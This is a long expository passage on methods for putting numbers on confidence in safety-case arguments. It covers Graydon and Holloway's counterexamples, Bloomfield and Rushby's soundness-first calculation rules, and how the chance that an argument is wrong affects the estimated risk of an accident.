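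Most of the papers support their technique with one worked example, in which the calculation gives a reasonable answer. One such success is little evidence that the technique would work on a different argument. Graydon and Holloway therefore tried to reproduce each example, then changed it to see whether the answer was still reasonable. They kept the original structure, weights and rules wherever they could, because a technique's inventors could have objected that fresh examples used the wrong weights or misapplied the technique.

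They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. Two of the others came without a worked example that they could reproduce. The last was Hobbs and Lloyd's network. They could reproduce only part of its example, and did not understand its statements well enough to vary them sensibly. It was unclear, for instance, what it meant to give developers a 20 percent chance of having their information when the manual did not define a safe state.

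### One bad hazard among many

Ayoub and colleagues call belief "sufficiency" and disbelief "insufficiency". Their example has two hazards. The developers have eliminated one and offer a formal proof as evidence, and the fault tree analysis and test results above concern the other. Graydon and Holloway increased the number of hazards to 21. The developers verify each of the first 20 with a separate proof rated 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and hazard 21 keeps the combined opinion of 0.815, 0.111 and 0.074. The technique averages the 21 opinions to assess the claim that all the hazards have been dealt with.

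Graydon and Holloway next suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so its proof does not show what it should. They rate this proof 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. In another variant, the proofs are fine, but the system's service record shows hazard 21 occurring far more often than the limit allows.

| Variant | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
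| All the evidence is in order | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| The proof for hazard 20 is undermined | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The service record contradicts the claim about hazard 21 | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Losing nearly all the support for one hazard lowers the result by less than 0.04, because that hazard has only 1/21 of the weight. Ayoub and colleagues give no exact test for accepting an argument, but they rejected one whose uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. All three of these would pass. An assessor who relied on the result might put a system into service even though its own record showed it was dangerous.

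Graydon and Holloway add that it might have been better to rate the faulty proof 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, since a proof of the wrong thing leaves us ignorant about hazard 20 and is not evidence that the hazard remains. They are right, and belief functions are meant to capture this distinction. But the sufficiency is 0.765 with either rating.

They then describe hazards 1 to 19 as a single hazard with a single proof. The machine hasn't changed, but the argument now has only three hazards, one of which has the undermined proof. They report that sufficiency falls from 0.765 to 0.079 and that the argument is now unacceptable. The 0.079 appears to be an arithmetic mistake. The three sufficiencies, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, add up to 1.665, which gives 0.079 when divided by the original 21 hazards but 0.555 when divided by the current three. The same correction changes insufficiency from 0.053 to 0.370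 and uncertainty from 0.868 to 0.075. Uncertainty is then low compared with sufficiency, so the argument would still pass.

The objection still holds in a milder form, because a fall from 0.765 to 0.555 is large for a change in wording. Their counterexample to Yamamoto's technique, which uses weighted averages, shows the same problem, and its arithmetic is correct. Yamamoto scores claims from −2, "strongly unsatisfied", to 2, "strongly satisfied". Suppose a system has ten hazards, the evidence for nine is perfect, and the only evidence on the tenth is the responsible engineer's opinion that it probably remains. The safety claim scores 1.85, but it scores 1.25 if somebody describes the nine hazards as one.

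An assessor could avoid this by giving the merged hazard nine times the weight of the other, which brings the score back to 1.85. Graydon and Holloway reply that the papers offer no guidance on weights apart from their examples, and the examples with hazards weight them equally. Even perfect weights would not solve the hidden hazard problem, because 1.85 is itself too favorable.

### Multiplying and voting

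Averaging hides one badly handled hazard among many well-handled ones. When a claim needs all its subclaims, Cyra and Górski's technique instead multiplies the confidence in each, which can make many small doubts look as serious as one large one. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 20 hazards. The assessor is sure that the developers have dealt with four of them, has "very high" confidence about thirteen and "high" confidence about three. The result is "very low" confidence that the system is safe. It is also "very low" for a system where the assessor is sure about 19 hazards and there is almost no support for the claim about the twentieth. Any threshold that rejected the second system would also reject the first.

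This is the same shrinkage that the product rule produced with the hundred premises. It is less dangerous than averaging, because it leads people to reject safe systems rather than accept unsafe ones. But people will soon lower a threshold that no realistic system can meet, and the case with the neglected hazard will then pass too.

Zeng, Lu and Zhong use a version of Dempster's rule to combine opinions about different requirements. In their example, engine software has to meet four safety requirements. Graydon and Holloway first supposed that nearly all the support for each requirement was at "very high confidence". When they moved the support for one requirement to "very low confidence", the share of the conclusion's support at "very high confidence" fell from 0.988 to 0.973. Dempster's rule is meant for combining sources that report on the same question, so it lets strong support for three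 requirements outweigh weak support for the fourth, even though evidence that the software starts the engine properly is not evidence that it prevents icing.

Genuine evidence can also give a misleading result when it conflicts. Duan and colleagues used Jøsang's rule to assess an airport X-ray scanner. Graydon and Holloway supposed that a complete proof supports the software (belief 0.95) and that a test fails (disbelief 0.95). Combining the two gives belief and disbelief in the software of 0.49 each. Adding a code inspection with a belief of only 0.60 raises belief to 0.51 and lowers disbelief to 0.47. Belief in the scanner's safety, which also rests on a separate timer, is 0.90 with the failed test and 0.91 after the inspection, compared with 0.94 in the original example. A misconfigured compiler could explain all the evidence, since neither the proof nor the inspection would reveal it.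 Good practice is to find out why the test failed, but someone who sees a figure of 0.91 might decide not to investigate.

Denney, Pai and Habli's network has a similar weakness because it takes weighted averages. In their example, a system relies on a pitot probe, which measures airspeed. When Graydon and Holloway supposed that the probe had failed too often in service, confidence in the safety claim dropped only from "high" to "medium".

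### Faults in the tables and the questions

Zhao and colleagues assess the argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. Their network includes a statement that the hazard list is complete. With 85 percent confidence in that statement, confidence in safety is 89.5 percent. When Graydon and Holloway raised the 85 percent to 99.9 percent, the result rose to 90.0 percent. When they lowered it to 0.1 percent, the result was still 86.4 percent.

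The reason lies in one table. It says that the premises are inadequate only if the list is incomplete and the missing information is obtainable, and that even then they are inadequate only 20 percent of the time. The assessor is 90 percent sure that A and B are gone. Confidence in safety therefore cannot fall below 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, whatever anyone thinks of the list. (The printed inputs put the chance that the information is obtainable at 85 percent, but only 20 percent reproduces the results. With 85 percent, distrusting the list would lower confidence to about 75 percent, which is still much too high.)

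A system can be safe even if its hazard list is poor, as we saw with the missing term. But the statement at the top of this network is that the claim of safety is *justified*, and a list that nobody trusts cannot justify it. Zhao and colleagues themselves called the table "very arbitrary" and said that experts should discuss it in practice.

The SERENE project's network, from a 1999 manual, describes a system by how often it fails and how severe its failures are. Graydon and Holloway compare two systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. The most common failure is the mildest in the good system and the most severe in the bad one. If we multiply each frequency by its severity and add up the results, the total risk is about 1 for the good system and 1,000,000 for the bad one. (Their table gives 10 for the good system.) The network cannot distinguish the two systems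 because it stores frequencies and severities separately, without recording which belong together. A separate calculation for each type of failure would fix this.

The simplest counterexample involves hardly any mathematics. Nair and colleagues score the trustworthiness of a hazard log by asking whether a different person verified it, whether the responsible manager is identified, whether attendance at the hazard workshops is recorded, and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Suppose two notoriously incompetent engineers work independently, their manager has documented this, their attendance is on record, and there is plenty of information showing that they are incompetent. An assessor can truthfully answer "absolutely" to all four questions, and the technique then gives very high confidence in a log that one incompetent engineer wrote and the other checked.

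It would be better to ask whether the staff are competent. But whoever wrote the checklist presumably thought they had asked that, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot discover the mistake.

### The replies and the answers to them

Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique might fail only in unusual cases, and that even a flawed one might beat the alternatives. To show this, someone would have to study how accurately ordinary assessors judge ordinary arguments with it. Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical test, one an experiment on students and the other a survey of experts, and neither test was strong enough to settle the question.

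If supporters say instead that the inputs in the counterexamples are unreasonable, Graydon and Holloway can point out that they took the weights and rules from the supporters' own papers. This answers the objection well for the weights but less well for the ratings, since Graydon and Holloway had to invent the undermined proof and the incompetent engineers. But engineers do make mistakes with proofs, and a method for assessing evidence has to cope with bad evidence.

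Another defense is that assessors need some way to measure confidence and nothing better exists. Graydon and Holloway reply that if we know equally little about a number and a verbal judgement, the number may be riskier because people tend to trust it more. They also reject the argument that calculation is better because it is systematic. People can review arguments systematically without numbers, and a systematic method can still produce consistent errors.

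Some papers appeal to the quality of the underlying mathematics. Nair and colleagues, for example, note that their theory satisfies several sensible conditions, such as that if every premise gets the same grade, the conclusion gets that grade too. Graydon and Holloway answer that other rules, such as taking the weaker of two assessments or taking their average, satisfy the same conditions but give different figures. Meeting the conditions therefore cannot show that any particular figure is right.

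These answers address whether anyone should rely on these techniques to decide that a critical system may enter service. They are convincing on that question because the burden of proof was on the papers, which did not meet it.

### What the counterexamples refute

Graydon and Holloway say they have not shown any error in the underlying theories of probability. In several cases, the theory rules out the bad result. "All 21 hazards have been dealt with" entails "hazard 20 has been dealt with", so the first claim cannot be more probable than the second. The same holds for belief in Dempster and Shafer's theory, because any support for a statement also supports whatever it entails. If belief in the claim about hazard 20 is 0.05, belief in the claim about all 21 can be at most 0.05, but the averaging rule gave 0.765. The mistake is therefore in that rule, which Ayoub and colleagues added to the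 theory, and someone who applied the theory strictly would have caught it.

That gives supporters of these theories some reassurance but no working method. Under strict probability, confidence in the 21 hazards together is at most 0.05, but this bound does not determine how likely an accident is if hazard 20 remains, or how the failures of the other proofs are related. The assessor has to supply those figures, as Bloomfield and Rushby did with their invented tables, and the NASA study found no trustworthy source for them.

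The study also did not measure how often the techniques give wrong results, or compare them with people who assess an argument by reading it. An unaided reviewer might also overlook the undermined proof among 20 good ones. The techniques could still be useful for less demanding purposes than approving a system, such as showing developers which evidence the result depends on most. Graydon and Holloway argue only that such uses would need their own evidence.

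### Methods since 2016

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would never calculate confidence for an argument with an undermined hazard, because it would already have failed the soundness test. That defense covers their own method, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites it as a reason for choosing Assurance 2.0. Other researchers have kept improving the calculation.

Herd and colleagues choose how to combine opinions according to the structure of the argument. They multiply opinions when a claim needs all its subclaims, use a version of "or" when any one subclaim is enough, and add up the observations only when several sources address the same claim. This avoids treating separate requirements as if they were several sources of evidence for one claim. They also give each step its own opinion about how far the premise supports the conclusion. In their small example, each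 step has belief 0.95 and uncertainty 0.05. With complete belief in all the evidence, the top claim gets belief 0.86 and uncertainty 0.14, so all of that uncertainty comes from the reasoning steps. With more realistic evidence, the top claim gets belief 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21.

Multiplication lets one badly supported hazard lower the result, as it should, but small doubts about many hazards also lower it. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their rules assume independent evidence and that this assumption is often false in practice, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends this family of methods to confidence that changes while a system is running.

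*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lets assessors describe their confidence in words, from "zero" to "certain". Each word stands for a range of values with blurred edges, so "high" might fully cover 0.6 to 0.8 and partly cover the values on either side. For each step of the argument, the assessor writes a rule that a reader can inspect, such as "if either subclaim is low, the parent claim is low". This addresses one of Diemert and Weber's complaints about earlier methods, that busy engineers cannot follow the mathematics and so have no reason to trust it.

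The choice of rule determines whether the method hides a bad hazard. *Certus* has a built-in rule that numbers the seven levels from 0 to 6, averages them and rounds down. If 20 hazards are "certain" and one is "zero", the average is 120 / 21, or about 5.7, which rounds down to 5, or "very high". A rule that takes the lowest level would give "zero". The language allows both, so the assessor has to know which one suits the argument. A reviewer can at least see which rule was chosen, which is harder with weights inside a formula.

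Graydon and Holloway had also doubted that anyone could apply such techniques to a full-sized argument. Zhao and colleagues' network needs twelve statements, nine probabilities and a table for every step, and Nair and colleagues' method adds at least 51 elements to the diagram for every piece of evidence. Diemert and Weber (2026) give the first estimate of the effort in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. For an argument of about 370 elements, the average across six published cases, they estimate 13 hours of work with *Certus*, 14 with Hobbs and Lloyd's networks and 26 with a Dempster-Shafer method.

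Those hours would be little time to spend on an airliner or a reactor. But they are estimates, since nobody timed an assessor. Diemert and Weber assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence, half a minute for each decision about a step, and software that fills in standard settings for four steps out of five. Judging the evidence takes up 11 of the 14 hours estimated for Bayesian networks. If each of the 132 pieces of evidence in their model took an hour to judge instead of five minutes, this part would take 132 hours, whichever theory the assessor then used to combine the judgements.

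## Checking soundness first and calculating confidence second

The averaging formula gave a good score to an argument containing a worthless proof, and nobody had to judge the proof first. In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby published a method in which people first decide whether an argument is sound, and calculate confidence only if it is. It replaces their product and sum-of-doubts rules, which they had withdrawn for general use that August. In the March 2026 revision, they recommend the calculation as an additional tool and keep indefeasibility and the search for objections as the main tests.

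### The order of work

Assessors first judge whether the argument is sound and search for defeaters, and they always calculate confidence last. Bloomfield and Rushby sometimes place the search for defeaters after the logical check and sometimes before it. The order of these two steps makes little difference, because a confirmed defeater means going back to the argument either way.

By the time confidence is calculated, only supporting material remains in the case. If a test failed, people have already found out why and dealt with the cause, so the assessor does not need a separate number for disbelief. This is the main reason Bloomfield and Rushby do without belief functions. They think methods based on belief functions are attempts to assess soundness, objections and strength all at once.

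Some doubts remain because people have accepted them. For example, a static-analysis tool may leave warnings it cannot resolve, which a person must then review and may misjudge. The risk might be tolerable with ten such warnings but not with a hundred. Once people have judged the combined risk negligible, the assessor can leave these doubts out of the calculation or estimate the probability that they will have no effect.

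The assessor then works upward from the evidence. Confidence in a useful claim is its posterior probability given the measured claim, multiplied by confidence in any side-claim. For a reasoning step with one subclaim, the formula is

conf(parent) = k × conf(subclaim) × conf(side-claim),

where "conf" means confidence and k is the same optional factor for the strength of the step as in the older rules. Normally k is 1. If it is 0.95, and the assessor has 0.8 confidence in the subclaim and 0.9 in the side-claim, confidence in the parent claim is 0.684.

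The main change is to steps with several subclaims. Logically these steps are all alike, because the argument is sound only if every subclaim is true. But developers divide claims for different reasons, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence differently for each reason.

### Removing concerns

They picture the possibilities as a rectangle. Each point is a scenario that is consistent with everything the case assumes and has some probability. A concern is a scenario in which the parent claim is false. At the start, the whole rectangle is in doubt. Each subclaim removes the concerns in some region, and the area of that region is the confidence the subclaim provides. The assessor needs to know how much of the rectangle the subclaims cover together.

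Testing and static analysis address the same doubt by different methods, so their regions overlap. To find the total area, we add the two regions and subtract the overlap, which we would otherwise count twice:

conf(parent) = conf(testing) + conf(analysis) − conf(overlap).

If the two methods fail independently, static analysis covers the same share of testing's region as it does of the whole rectangle. The overlap is then conf(testing) × conf(analysis). In terms of doubt, the formula simplifies to

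doubt(parent) = doubt(testing) × doubt(analysis).

Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that testing rules out unreachable code and 90 percent sure that static analysis does. The doubts are 5 and 10 percent. If they are independent, the doubt in the parent claim is their product, 0.5 percent, so confidence in that claim is 99.5 percent. The assumption of independence matters more when confidence is low. For two subclaims at 49 percent, the rule gives 74 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49 percent, if the subclaims are true in exactly the same cases, to 98 percent, if they are never true together.

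Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this departs from the logical reading of the step. Soundness requires both subclaims to be true, whereas the calculation gives full credit if either method has removed the concern. The wording of the subclaims therefore matters. In the example as given earlier, one subclaim was that the software contains no unreachable code *of the kinds that testing can expose*. The parent claim entails this subclaim, so an assessor who is 95 percent sure of the subclaim cannot be 99.5 percent sure of the parent. Multiplying the doubts makes sense only if the 95 percent is confidence that testing rules out unreachable code of every kind.

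The rule can also count the same confidence twice, because each posterior probability includes the assessor's prior belief. Suppose the assessor was already 80 percent sure that the program was clean, and that testing alone would raise this to the 95 percent above and static analysis alone to the 90 percent. If the two reports are independent once we know whether the program is clean, Bayes' theorem gives 97.7 percent for both together. That leaves 2.3 percent doubt, more than four times what the rule gives.

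When developers divide a claim by hazard, component or operating condition, each subclaim removes concerns only in its own part of the rectangle, and the parts do not overlap. The assessor estimates what share of the total concern each part contains, which is its weight, and how confident they are within that part. The covered area is then a weighted average:

conf(parent) = weight 1 × conf 1 + weight 2 × conf 2 + …

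For a system with two hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby use three parts: hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone, and everything else, including both at once. If these contain 60, 30 and 10 percent of the risk, and the assessor is 90, 95 and 80 percent confident about them, the weighted average is 90.5 percent. A side-claim states that the parts do not overlap and cover everything. Multiplying by 99 percent confidence in that claim gives 89.6 percent. Unlike the product, an average does not shrink just because the argument has more parts, so a hundred parts at 99 percent still average 99 percent.

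Sometimes one subclaim removes only concerns that another also removes. Its region then lies inside the other's and adds nothing, so confidence in the parent claim is the higher of the two figures. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments in themselves, but the calculation gives a cautious figure when nobody can show that two methods are independent. For testing and static analysis, that figure is 95 percent.

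One formula therefore covers all these situations, and only the overlap differs. The overlap is the product of the two confidences if the subclaims are independent, the smaller confidence if one region contains the other, and zero if the regions are separate. Bloomfield and Rushby take this uniformity as a sign that their treatment is correct. It shows that the rules are consistent with each other, but an assessor still has to decide whether the covered area is the right quantity for a given claim.

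In a cumulative argument, each subclaim depends on the success of the ones before it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* considers the claim that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. For that claim to hold, monitoring has to detect a new kind of cyberattack within one day. The developer then has to update the safety case within five days of detection and take the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

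In the picture, the scenarios with timely revision lie inside those with timely detection, and those with timely removal lie inside both. The argument needs all three, so the assessor wants the area of the innermost region. The chain rule of probability gives it:

P(detection) × P(revision | detection) × P(removal | detection and revision).

The estimates were 48, 81 and 56 percent, so the result is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or 21.8 percent. The old product rule gives the same answer, while the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero because the doubts add up to 115 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the 21.8 percent figure exact here because each subclaim already describes what happens once the previous step has succeeded. But it is exact only for the chance that every step meets its own deadline. The system could still come offline within a week if detection took two days and the revision only three.

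*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also reports that, under both older rules, a fragment with just seven components needs 99.3 percent confidence in each one to reach 95 percent overall.

For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a Bayesian network for the step in question. They think it would be even better to have a separately justified theory of how two particular kinds of evidence combine, such as a theory of which faults a form of testing detects and which static analysis detects.

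### One set of inputs, seven results

Bloomfield and Rushby apply all these rules and the two older ones to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the cumulative argument, they assume that the second subclaim has a probability of 0.89 if the first is true, and that the third has a probability of 0.95 if the first two are true.

| Relationship between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
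|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown (sum of doubts) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent (product) | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Separate parts with equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Separate parts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| Contained | The largest of the three | 0.9 |
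| Diverse and independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

The values match those printed in December 2025, but one of the printed calculations contains an error. Bloomfield and Rushby give the weighted average as 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85, which equals 0.86, not the printed 0.865. They evidently swapped the last two confidences, because the correct order gives 0.865.

The doubt about the parent claim ranges from 45 percent to 0.3 percent, a factor of 150. Every row uses the same individual confidences, though the cumulative row adds some conditional figures, so almost all of the difference comes from how the assessor thinks the subclaims are related. Someone who mistakes three necessary conditions for three diverse methods could report 99.7 percent confidence when it is only guaranteed to be at least 55 percent.

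### The reply to Graydon and Holloway

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby suspected that the methods in the NASA study failed because they were doing "double duty", measuring an argument's strength while also implicitly having to establish its soundness. They planned to try the counterexamples on their own method. In a later report they went through the main types of counterexample and concluded that none succeeds.

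Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the argument with 21 hazards and one undermined proof would fail the soundness check, so the assessment would stop until somebody corrected the case. A service record that contradicted a claim would also stop the assessment, because reviewers would raise it as a defeater.

They reply similarly to the counterexample in which confidence in the hazard list barely affected confidence in safety. If nobody trusts the list, reviewers reject the side-claim that it is complete. If people trust it but are not certain, the new method multiplies confidence in the hazard claims by confidence in the side-claim. With 90 percent confidence in the hazard claims, the result is 76.5 percent when confidence in the list is 85 percent, and 89.9 percent when it is 99.9 percent. Zhao and colleagues' network gave 89.5 and 90.0 percent.

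Checking soundness first is a good answer to the worry that a high score could excuse a known flaw, but it helps less with flaws reviewers have missed. If they overlook the wrong premises in the theorem prover, they will accept the proof and give the claim high confidence, and the calculation has no other source of information about the claim.

The reply also depends mainly on the soundness check. The average for separate parts uses the same arithmetic as the formula Graydon and Holloway criticized in Ayoub and colleagues' method, so applying it to the 21 hazards without checking soundness would give the same 0.765. Bloomfield and Rushby say that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many.

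### What is left for the number to do

They argue that numbers can still reveal a subclaim that people have judged true but with less certainty than the rest, which a yes-or-no verdict cannot record. Suppose reviewers accept the claims about 21 hazards, with 99 percent confidence in 20 of them and 80 percent in the last. The average is 98.1 percent, compared with 99 percent if the last claim were as strong as the others. Few people would investigate so small a difference. They would notice the weak claim by reading the individual estimates, without needing the calculation.

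The product gives a better warning, falling from 81 percent to 65 percent when confidence in one of the 21 claims drops from 99 to 80 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest keeping the product and the sum of doubts as supplements, to help find places that deserve another look. They also expect that people will sometimes need to revisit the logic during the numerical stage, for example when a developer has assumed that a component fails in only one way and an estimate of the probabilities shows otherwise.

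The other uses they propose are comparing arguments and deciding where to spend money. A manager can make these decisions with figures that are all somewhat too high or too low, as long as the differences between them are about right. Suppose the developers could raise the weakest of the three subclaims in the table from 0.8 to 0.9. Confidence in the parent claim would rise by 10 percentage points under the sum of doubts, 7.7 under the product, 3.3 under the equal average and 0.15 under the rule for diverse subclaims. It would not rise at all if the weakest subclaim lay within the strongest. Whether the work is worth paying for therefore depends on how the subclaims are related, which somebody has to establish first.

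When that relationship is unclear, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying several rules and investigating further if the results differ much. This may be the best use of the method. A large difference shows that the argument depends on an assumption about how its parts fit together, and reviewers can then ask for evidence for that assumption. Once the estimates exist, the comparison requires only simple arithmetic. This is an advantage because, as Diemert and Weber note, earlier work found that the extra effort of quantitative methods discourages practitioners from adopting them.

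### Three checks on the arithmetic

The soundness check filters out many bad arguments before the rules are applied, but the rules must also give sensible results for the arguments that pass. The following three checks are an independent analysis using figures from Bloomfield and Rushby's report.

Averaging confidence in the subclaims can overstate confidence in the parent claim. As with the 21 hazards, a parent claim that needs all its subclaims cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. Suppose an assessor is 99, 97 and 92 percent sure that the developers have eliminated each of three hazards. Confidence that they have eliminated all three can be at most 92 percent, and by the sum of doubts (1 + 3 + 8 = 12 percent) it is at least 88 percent. The average is 96 percent, which is too high however the hazards are related.

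Averaging is coherent if the parts are situations and exactly one of them will occur. Suppose the next flight is equally likely to meet clear weather, rain or fog, and a landing system works in these conditions with probability 99, 97 and 92 percent respectively. The probability that it works on that flight is the average, 96 percent. This follows from the law of total probability, on which Bloomfield and Rushby base their rule. But the claim that the system works in all three kinds of weather is stronger than the claim about a single flight, and its probability is at most 92 percent.

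The average can also be read as the share of risk the developers can expect to have removed. If each of the three hazards accounts for a third of the total risk, that share is 96 percent. This would be useful to know, but it isn't the probability that the system is free of hazards.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves average confidence levels of 99, 97 and 92 percent in an argument that a program is correct. The subclaims are that the specification is correct, the program passed its tests, and the test oracle is correct. These are not separate situations, so the condition for averaging does not hold. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the calculation treats the subclaims as independent, although they are not. Yet if the subclaims were independent and the argument needed all of them, the product rule would apply and give 88.3 percent. A program can be correct even when the oracle is faulty, so the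 true figure might be the 96 percent average, but averaging provides no reason to think so.

The choice between the average and the product affects how large an improvement appears. In a revised version of the argument, reviews of the oracle and a check on the specification's testability raise confidence in the oracle from 92 to 98 percent. This raises the average by 2 points, to 98 percent, and the product by almost 6 points, to 94.1 percent.

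In the unreachable-code example, testing at 95 percent and static analysis at 90 percent together gave 99.5 percent confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose 90 percent confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent, and multiply to get 89.5 percent. Adding static analysis has therefore lowered confidence, because testing alone gave 95 percent, though Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. Developers could raise the score by deleting the static analysis, which is the same fault that the older rules had. Static analysis improves the result only if the assessor is more than 95.5 percent sure of the side-claim.

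The cause is that multiplying by confidence in the side-claim gives the parent claim no credit at all when the side-claim is false. But if the two methods turn out to share their blind spots, the test results are still there. Suppose confidence in testing would remain at 95 percent in that situation, and that static analysis would then add nothing. Overall confidence is

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905,

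or about 99 percent. The 89.5 percent is a valid minimum on these assumptions, but a poor one, since testing alone already guarantees 95. An assessor who cannot estimate what happens when the methods are dependent could at least report the higher of the two minimums.

Graydon and Holloway object that averaging confidence across subclaims makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of how to divide the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the objection with two subclaims at 95 and 50 percent, which average 72.5 percent. If developers replace the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent. They call this example contrived, because subclaims normally follow natural divisions, and where developers do have a choice, confidence in the parts will change to compensate. For example, if developers divided a test campaign into ten, each smaller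 campaign would justify less confidence than the whole.

That is true of the test campaign. But to keep the average at 72.5 percent, confidence in each smaller subclaim would have to fall to about 75 percent, and nothing in the method ensures this.

With hazards, confidence changes in the opposite direction. If an assessor is 95 percent sure that the developers have dealt with all ten hazards, they must be at least 95 percent sure about each one, because a claim about one hazard is weaker than a claim about ten. If the hazards are independent and equally likely to remain, confidence in each is about 99.5 percent. Replacing the single claim with these ten raises the average with the 50 percent subclaim from 72.5 to 95 percent, a larger rise than in the objection.

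Proper weights largely remove the problem. If the original subclaim covered half of the total concern, each of its ten replacements should have a weight of 5 percent. With 95 percent confidence in each replacement, the average stays at 72.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby's general rule already requires this, because they define a weight as a share of the concern. The error comes from giving every subclaim the same weight. But somebody has to estimate the weights, and the result is still only an average. If the system is safe only when both original subclaims are true, confidence in its safety cannot exceed 50 percent, and reviewers should have rejected the argument before anyone calculated an average.

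## From confidence in an argument to the chance of failure

Regulators who license a reactor or an airliner want to know how likely an accident is. Suppose the developers conclude that the chance is one in a billion. They reached that figure by assuming that their argument is right, but careful arguments by competent people are sometimes wrong. Even a small chance of error can outweigh the risk the developers calculated, so a decision about risk has to take into account how likely the argument is to be wrong. This is the strongest practical reason for putting a number on confidence.

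### Probabilities inside and outside the argument

A claim in a safety case can include a probability, such as "the shutdown system fails less than once in a million demands". Developers support such a claim with test results, component failure rates, and a statistical theory that connects this evidence to the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an internal probabilistic assessment. In an external assessment, the claim contains no probability ("the software has no critical faults"), and the assessor assigns it a degree of confidence, for example by the rules in the previous section.

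As in the earlier example of the shutdown system, the assessor's confidence is not a failure rate. An assessor who is 99.9 percent sure that the software has no critical faults may be wrong, and the software might then fail every day.

When a safety case needs an explicit reliability figure, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to put the figure in the top claim and build the argument to justify it. The developers then have to cite a theory of reliability that suits their system, and reviewers can challenge it. A calculation made outside the argument is much more approximate because it applies the same general rules to every argument. It also yields confidence in a claim rather than a failure rate.

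Developers can also infer a failure rate from compliance with a standard. Aviation guidance links Level A of DO-178C to one failure in a billion and Level D to one in a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, are skeptical of such inferences. They found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still had not agreed on what its recommended practices show about a system's reliability.

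### Allowing for a wrong argument

An internal figure is only as good as the argument for it, so a decision maker needs the external assessment too. The rules of probability combine them:

P(accident) = P(accident | argument right) × P(argument right) + P(accident | argument wrong) × P(argument wrong).

Suppose the claimed risk is one in a billion, the assessor is 99 percent confident in the argument, and the risk would be one in 100,000 if the argument failed. The total is

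0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developers refined their analysis until the claimed risk was one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. Raising confidence in the argument to 99.9 percent would cut it by almost nine-tenths.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risks. One of their examples is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven. Physicists had used an argument of about 30 steps to estimate that the collider had a less than two in a billion chance per year of creating a dangerous form of matter. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would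 be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural high-energy collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the visible stars. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare survival may be. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger here.

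Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed risk is one in a billion, a mistake is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than claimed, because almost any other value is higher. If the claimed risk were, say, 40 percent, a mistake could just as easily mean that the risk is lower.

### The risk nobody knows

The formula needs the risk of an accident if the argument is wrong. Like the missing term in the product rule, this figure cannot come from the argument itself. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted the same gap in mathematical proofs about programs: if we learned that a proof was mistaken, the program's failure rate could still be anything from very low to very high. With the other figures in the example unchanged, the total depends heavily on this unknown:

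| Risk if the argument is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues therefore work backward from the risk people would accept. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, out of the 6.5 billion people then alive. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They see no good reason to believe it is that low. A second, independent argument would help, because a disaster would then be a serious possibility only if both arguments were wrong.

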